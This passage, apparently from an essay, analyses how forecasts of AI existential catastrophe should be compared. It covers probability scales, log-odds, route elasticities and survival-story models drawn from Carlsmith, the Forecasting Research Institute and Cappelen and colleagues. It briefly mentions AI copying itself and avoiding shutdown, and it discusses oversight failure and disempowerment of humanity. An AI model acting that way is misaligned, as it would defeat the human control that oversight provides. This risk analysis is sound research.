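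Routes to catastrophe outside the chain could explain some of Kokotajlo's gap, because the spreadsheet's column for overall estimates doesn't require all six premises to be true. Lifland's entry gives an idea of how much these routes might add. He put the risk at 30% for Carlsmith's argument and at 35% to 40% for any existential catastrophe caused by AI.

A direct estimate isn't necessarily better than a multiplied one. Carlsmith points out that forecasting the conclusion directly can hide how many things have to happen first. Garfinkel's product of 0.4% was lower than he expected. He thought the long list of premises might have biased it downwards, but acknowledged that the argument may need that many steps.

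Good Judgment also asked the superforecasters about a shorter chain. They gave a 40% chance of AGI by 2070 and, if that happened, a 6% chance of an existential catastrophe from out-of-control AGI by 2200. These multiply to 2.4%, more than ten times the product of the six medians. The later deadline must account for some of the difference, and the two chains also describe different events. Even the estimate for the first step depends on the wording, since the superforecasters gave APS systems by 2070 an 80% chance, twice their figure for AGI.

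A fairer comparison would keep Carlsmith's definitions and deadline, and ask each person directly for the chance of a trillion dollars of damage, of permanent disempowerment and of catastrophe. Multiplying the superforecasters' median answers for each step gives about 10%, 0.5% and 0.2%. If their direct answers were 10%, 2% and 1%, for example, most of the discrepancy between the direct and multiplied estimates would come from the disempowerment step.

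## High risks, other scales and several routes to catastrophe

Log shares compare the probabilities people assign to catastrophe, so two people who both think it likely can seem to agree even if one sees a much better chance of avoiding it. They also treat the total risk as the product of a single chain of premises, although AI might cause a catastrophe in several ways. Both choices affect which premise seems to matter most.

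### One disagreement on four scales

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI risk. Eleven were sceptics, of whom nine were superforecasters and two were specialists. The other eleven, the "concerned" participants, were all specialists, recommended by people in the effective altruism movement and by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project. Over eight weeks they read, made forecasts and argued online. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

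Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024) that the final median estimate of the chance of AI causing an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20% in the concerned group and 0.12% among the sceptics. They counted human extinction as a catastrophe, as well as a collapse that kept world population below a million or world output below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years.

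| Scale | Sceptics | Concerned group | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe, as a ratio | 0.12% | 20% | 167 times |
| Chance of catastrophe, in points | 0.12% | 20% | 19.9 points |
| Odds of catastrophe | 0.0012 | 0.25 | 208 times |
| Chance of avoiding catastrophe | 99.88% | 80% | 1.25 times |

The 0.1% and 25% that Lohn compares match the project's two medians before the participants had discussed anything. In one place he calls the 25% a forecast of extinction, though the study's definition was broader than that.

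The scale affects who seems to have changed their mind. The concerned group lowered its estimate by 5 percentage points and the sceptics raised theirs by 0.02, so the concerned group seems to have made almost all the movement. As a proportion, both groups changed their estimates by a fifth. Many participants said the project's arguments weren't the reason for their changes. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates pointed instead to the attention AI risk had received from politicians and the public since the release of GPT-4.

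The scale can also affect the search for cruxes. The participants looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would bring the two groups closer together. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. On average, the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 points to 21.5.

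To show how informative the better questions were, Rosenberg and colleagues describe a concerned participant at 25% who would drop to 6.2% if a certain event happened, and a sceptic at 1% who would rise to 3.37% if a different event happened. The concerned participant's estimate would fall by 18.8 percentage points, while the sceptic's would rise by only 2.4. But these are changes by factors of 4.0 and 3.4, so the two events are almost equally important on a log scale. Selecting questions by percentage points alone will favour those that could reassure worried people over those that could alarm sceptics.

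The study defined powerful AI as AI that outperforms people in more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of mental work. Both groups expected it by 2100, with the sceptics giving it a 90% chance and the concerned group 88%. Disagreement about whether such AI will exist therefore explains almost none of the gap on any scale. Some of it comes from differing views on how quickly AI will take over from people. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450.

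The groups' estimates were much closer when they were asked about the next thousand years and a wider range of bad outcomes, including the loss of half the population and very low well-being. The concerned group put the chance of at least one of these outcomes at 40%, and the sceptics put it at 30%. These estimates differ by a factor of 1.3 in risk, 1.6 in odds and 1.2 in the chance of avoiding all the outcomes. The choice of scale matters much less when neither estimate is close to 0% or 100%.

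The same results can rank in opposite orders when compared by ratio and by percentage points. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives expert forecasts of a catastrophe directly caused by AI in which more than 10% of the people alive die within five years. The experts considered one world where AI progresses slowly until 2030 and another where it progresses rapidly.

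| Catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 12.5 | 0.9 points |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% | 5 | 4 points |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% | 5 | 8 points |

Rapid progress makes the largest proportional difference to the risk by 2030, but the largest difference in points to the risk by 2100.

### When both people expect catastrophe

Suppose Grace and Henry agree that every step in a chain leading to catastrophe is certain except one, which Grace puts at 90% and Henry at 99.9%. Their estimates of the risk of catastrophe are then also 90% and 99.9%, which differ by a factor of only 1.11. But their estimates of the chance of avoiding catastrophe are 10% and 0.1%, which differ by a factor of 100.

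This could easily lead them to different decisions. Suppose a desperate plan would give humanity a 5% chance of survival whatever else happened. Grace should reject it, because it would halve the chance she thinks we already have, but Henry should accept it, because it would multiply the chance he thinks we have by 50.

Safety engineers make this sort of comparison on a log scale called nines of reliability, which *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) recommends for thinking about AI. A system that works 90% of the time has one nine, one that works 99% of the time has two, and one that works 99.9% of the time has three. Each extra nine divides the chance of failure by ten. The logarithm of the risk of catastrophe measures the nines of humanity's safety, which suits people who think we are fairly safe. Grace and Henry think catastrophe is likely, so their nines measure the probability of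 catastrophe instead, which Grace puts at 90% (one nine) and Henry at 99.9% (three nines).

A near-certain step can therefore explain a large disagreement, but only if the other steps are near-certain too. If Grace and Henry both put some other step at 50%, she estimates a 55% chance of survival and he estimates 50%. The difference between her 90% and his 99.9% then hardly matters, because most of the chance of survival in both estimates comes from the other step.

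Steps also stop being interchangeable on the survival scale. Soares gave his three steps probabilities of 85%, 95% and 95%, which leaves a 23% chance of survival. Halving his 15% doubt about the first step would cut the chance of survival by 29%, compared with 9% for halving either of his 5% doubts.

### Which scale suits which question

| Scale | 0.12% and 20% | 90% and 99.9% | Question it suits |
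|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio of risks | 167 | 1.11 | How much is it worth paying to remove a given fraction of the risk? |
| Percentage points | 19.9 | 9.9 | How much do the expected losses differ? |
| Ratio of odds | 208 | 111 | How much evidence separates the two people? |
| Ratio of chances of survival | 1.25 | 100 | How much hope is there to protect or increase? |

If two people think a catastrophe would be equally bad, but one puts the risk at 20% and the other at 0.12%, the first should value a research programme that would halve the risk about 167 times as highly as the second. The programme removes 10 percentage points of risk by the first person's estimate and 0.06 by the second's. If it would instead remove the same number of points by both estimates, they should value it equally.

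Odds are useful for questions about evidence because evidence multiplies them by its likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if catastrophe is coming divided by its probability if it isn't. A sceptic at 0.12% would need evidence with a ratio of 208 to reach 20%. Grace would need a ratio of 111 to reach Henry's estimate. Log-odds also treat the two ends of the scale alike, so a change is the same size whether we measure the probability of catastrophe or of survival.

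But the steps of a chain don't have equal effects on this scale. A small change in a step's log-odds changes the total's log-odds by that amount multiplied by

(1 − p_i)/(1 − P)

For Carlsmith's chain, this is 0.63 for alignment difficulty and 0.05 for the final premise. If new evidence doubled the odds of alignment difficulty, its probability would rise from 40% to 57% and the total from 5.1% to 7.3%. Equally strong evidence for the final premise would raise its probability from 95% to 97.4% and the total to only 5.3%. The effects differ because the same strength of evidence changes the two premises by different percentages, although an equal percentage change in either would have the same effect on the total.

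Answers of 0% or 100% don't fit on every scale. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) compares the answers of AI models with those of 1,321 AI researchers, and the middle 90% of the researchers' answers ran from 0% to 70%. That range is 70 points wide, but the ratio between its ends is undefined because the lower end is zero. An answer of 100% would cause the same problem on the survival scale, because it implies a zero chance of survival.

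People's risk estimates can differ by any factor and still support the same decision, if they agree on a threshold for acting and their estimates are all above it. One sceptic in the 2023 project wrote that a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying should lead to the same policies as a 25% chance, because both are far too high.

### Several routes to the same catastrophe

Blocking one step in a chain often doesn't prevent the catastrophe, although a chain model assumes that it does. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* distinguishes a conjunctive model, in which several conditions must all hold, from a disjunctive one, in which any of several is enough. Real risks can combine the two, so that disaster follows if A and B both happen, or if C happens.

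Call each sufficient set of steps a route. If no two routes can both happen, the total is the sum of their probabilities:

P = R_1 + R_2 + ... + R_m

Each R is a product of steps. Raising a step by 1% raises every route that contains it by 1% and leaves the other routes alone. The total therefore rises by 1% multiplied by the share of the risk that passes through that step:

elasticity of step i = (sum of the routes that contain step i)/P

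A step that every route needs still has an elasticity of 1. Any other step has less.

Suppose there is a 50% chance that somebody builds a dangerous system. If they do, it can cause a catastrophe by one route that needs two further steps, with probabilities of 20% and 10%, or by a separate route with a probability of 8%. The total is

0.5 × (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.08) = 5%

| Step | Probability | Elasticity | Total if the step falls a hundredfold |
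|---|---|---|---|
| Shared first step | 50% | 1 | 0.05% |
| First route, step one | 20% | 0.2 | 4.01% |
| First route, step two | 10% | 0.2 | 4.01% |
| Second route | 8% | 0.8 | 1.04% |

If the first route were the only one, cutting the 10% to 0.1% would divide the total by 100. With both routes, the same cut lowers the total only from 5% to about 4%. To reach a very low total, a critic would have to doubt either the shared step or both routes.

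The elasticities also change as the steps' probabilities change. Once the 10% step has fallen to 0.1%, the first route accounts for only 0.25% of the total risk, so lowering that step further barely changes the total. If the step instead became certain, the total would rise to 14%, and the first route would account for 71% of it.

If two routes can both happen, a route's elasticity is the share of catastrophes that wouldn't have happened without it. Suppose two independent routes each have a 50% chance, for a total of 75%. Only the first route happens in a third of catastrophes, so cutting its probability by 10%, to 45%, lowers the total by only 3.3%, to 72.5%.

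If AI progresses rapidly, the median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 forecasts attributes about 67% of the risk of a global catastrophe this century to AI. If progress is slow, the figure is roughly 30%. Making AI catastrophes 10% less likely would therefore reduce the risk from all causes by about 6.7% with rapid progress and 3% with slow progress, if the other risks stayed the same.

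Adding even a small risk from other routes can greatly reduce the ratio between two people's estimates. Carlsmith's total is about 230,000 times Thorstad's. If both added one percentage point for routes outside the six premises, their totals would be 6.1% and 1.0%, and the ratio would fall to 6.1. Thorstad's 0.1% for alignment difficulty and 0.5% for disempowerment would then have almost no effect on his total. He might well refuse to add the point, but then he and Carlsmith would disagree about the other routes as well as those two steps.

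### Whether catastrophe or survival needs more to go right

*AI x-risk, approximately ordered by embarrassment* criticises forecasts like Carlsmith's because splitting a single story of failure into steps can miss other dangers. Soares and Lifland go further and think Carlsmith has the structure of the problem backwards, since many things must go right for humanity to survive and any one of several failures could be fatal.

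Lifland compares AI policy to a strategy board game, where good players aim for positions from which they will probably win. For humanity, a winning position would have aligned systems in charge and a close to zero chance of anyone building a dangerous rival. A useful intermediate position might be an agreement among the leading developers to slow down, while less powerful AI systems help to prevent others from building dangerous ones. He argues that listing steps towards catastrophe leads people to ask whether a particular system will take over, although survival requires that no developer anywhere deploys a system that does.

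The number of developers can greatly affect the risk. If 20 developers each have an independent 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one does is 64%. Making one of them perfectly safe lowers this only to 62%. A factor that affects all 20, such as whether a cheap and reliable method of alignment exists, matters far more than any one developer's behaviour.

Carlsmith replied that the question of how humanity might reach a very good future was too broad for his report, because the answer would have to cover misuse of aligned systems, disappointing futures without any obvious disaster, and risks unrelated to AI. But he agreed that it was important to ask how likely we are to reach a state in which nobody deploys a system that disempowers humanity. Lifland accepted that the other risks were outside the report's scope, but maintained that even a forecast limited to obvious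 catastrophes needs to consider which states would be stable enough to prevent them.

If survival does need several things to go right, the chance of survival is found by multiplying the probabilities of the steps. Soares's imagined forecaster gives humanity a 22.5% chance of survival and puts the chance of having enough time to prepare at 50%. Suppose a second forecaster puts that step at only 5% but agrees about the other two. The second forecaster's chance of survival is then 2.25%, a tenth of the first's, entirely because of the one low estimate. Their risks of catastrophe, 77.5% and 97.75%, differ by a factor of only 1.26. The log ratios of the steps add up to the log ratio of the survival chances, so the log of the survival chance is the natural scale for dividing their disagreement among the steps.

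A commenter on Bates's essay argued that some of its premises aren't necessary for a catastrophe of this kind. The commenter agreed that someone must be able to build the systems, but not that there must be strong incentives to build them. People might do it out of curiosity or excitement, just as some scientists do dangerous research on viruses with little to gain. The commenter also argued that alignment doesn't have to be difficult, because even if a safe method were easy to find, somebody would try another one. The commenter accepted that the later premises are necessary, but thought they would be false only if several unlikely things happened, such as a single AI becoming dominant or society becoming extremely resilient to attack.

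Carlsmith had already considered these two exceptions. He told earlier critics that almost any catastrophe of the kind he describes would involve his last three premises, so if one happened despite a false premise, that premise would most likely be incentives or alignment difficulty. He mentioned systems built out of scientific curiosity, and systems that people deploy by accident even though they don't look attractive to use. He doubted that such cases made up more than about half of the risk.

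On that view, incentives and alignment difficulty each have an elasticity of at least 0.5, so halving the probability of alignment difficulty would cut the total by between a quarter and a half. Disempowerment would still have an elasticity of 1 if a reason for doubting it applied equally to all the routes. The argument that governments could shut down any rogue AI probably would apply equally, since it doesn't depend on why somebody built the system. Allowing for more routes therefore reduces the importance of the alignment premise, on which Carlsmith's reviewers disagree, more than that of the disempowerment premise, on which he and the superforecasters disagree.

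Adding up routes can exaggerate the risk, in a kind of reverse multiple-stage fallacy. If people avoid small probabilities because they feel overconfident, a long enough list of routes can make any disaster look likely. Suppose there are ten separate routes, each with a true probability of 1%. Someone who gives each of them 5% to be cautious gets a total of 50% instead of 10%. People rarely write out such a sum. More often they say that things can go wrong in many ways and conclude that the risk must be high, which makes the exaggeration harder to spot. They may also count the overlap between routes more than once. For example, three independent routes at 40% each add up to 120%, but the chance that at least one happens is 78%.

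### Multiplying the ways to survive

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026), in *AI Survival Stories*, avoid listing the routes to catastrophe by listing the ways to escape it. They describe four:

- **Technical plateau:** scientific obstacles stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- **Cultural plateau:** humanity bans the research that would make it so.
- **Alignment:** extremely powerful systems exist, but their goals keep them from destroying us.
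- **Oversight:** people can reliably detect and disable any system that wants to destroy us.

Humanity is destroyed only if all four layers of protection fail, so the risk is the product of their failure probabilities, each conditional on the earlier failures. Grossi's example of four layers is a commentary on this model. The model is still a chain, and each failure probability still has an elasticity of 1, but it no longer depends on whether a dangerous AI would use weapons, a virus or economic power.

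The paper works through the estimates of five imaginary people. The middle columns give the chance that each story succeeds if the earlier ones fail.

| Person | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Humanity is destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
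| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

The pessimist gives each story a 90% chance of failing and the strong optimist gives it 10%, a ratio of 9. Over four stories, their estimates of the chance of destruction differ by a factor of 9⁴, or 6,561. Cappelen and colleagues describe this as a difference in the chance of survival, but the pessimist's chance of survival is 34.4% and the optimist's is 99.99%, a difference of only a factor of 2.9.

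High confidence in any one story has a large effect on the total risk. Raising the chance that oversight succeeds from 90% to 99% divides the risk by ten, while raising it from 10% to 19% divides it by only 1.1, although both are increases of nine percentage points. Optimists who all think oversight will very probably work may therefore give very different estimates of the risk.

The new list can also draw attention to different premises. Suppose somebody is 99% sure that governments would ban dangerous AI research in time. Carlsmith's list has no step for a ban, so this person would have to lower their estimate for incentives, high-impact failures or several steps at once. In the survival model, the same confidence is a single failure probability of 1%, which reduces the risk a hundredfold and would stand out next to other people's estimates.

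The cultural plateau fan's risk estimate is 2.2 times the alignment fan's. On a log scale, alignment accounts for 59% of that gap, oversight for 51%, technical plateau for 7% and cultural plateau for −17%. The cultural plateau fan has the most faith in a ban but still ends up with the higher estimate because they have so little faith in alignment and oversight.

Cappelen and colleagues conclude that the risk is probably at least 5%. If the two kinds of plateau together have at most an 80% chance of saving us, there is at least a 20% chance of extremely powerful AI. Keeping the risk below 5% then requires alignment or oversight to succeed more than 75% of the time. This estimate isn't directly comparable with Carlsmith's 5%, which covers the period up to 2070. Cappelen and colleagues consider a few thousand years, which leaves more time for AI to become powerful and for oversight to fail.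 They also count near-extinction and the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices as catastrophes, but not the mere loss of political control.

In *Estimating the Probability of AI Existential Catastrophe*, the philosopher Leonard Dung points out that this method will overestimate the risk if it leaves out a way to survive. For instance, many powerful AI systems might keep one another in check even though people can't control any of them. Carlsmith's method, by contrast, will underestimate the risk if it leaves out a route to catastrophe. Dung therefore recommends using both methods, with survival stories giving an upper bound on the risk and chains of steps towards catastrophe giving a lower bound.

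Cappelen and colleagues accepted the point in principle and were willing to add a fifth story for rival AI systems, but they doubted that the overestimate was large. If you list the obvious reasons a friend might miss your party, such as illness or a better party, it would be odd if the friend missed it for a reason not on the list. In the moderate optimist's case, a missing story would lower the risk from 6.25% to about 3% if it had a 50% chance of succeeding in worlds where the other four had failed. With a 20% chance, it would lower the risk only to 5%.

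Dung suggests using the two methods to check each other. If someone's estimate from the steps to catastrophe is higher than their estimate from the ways to survive, at least one of their numbers must be wrong. Both calculations must use the same deadline and definition of catastrophe. Passing the check doesn't prove that the true risk lies between the two results, because a complete list can still contain bad estimates.
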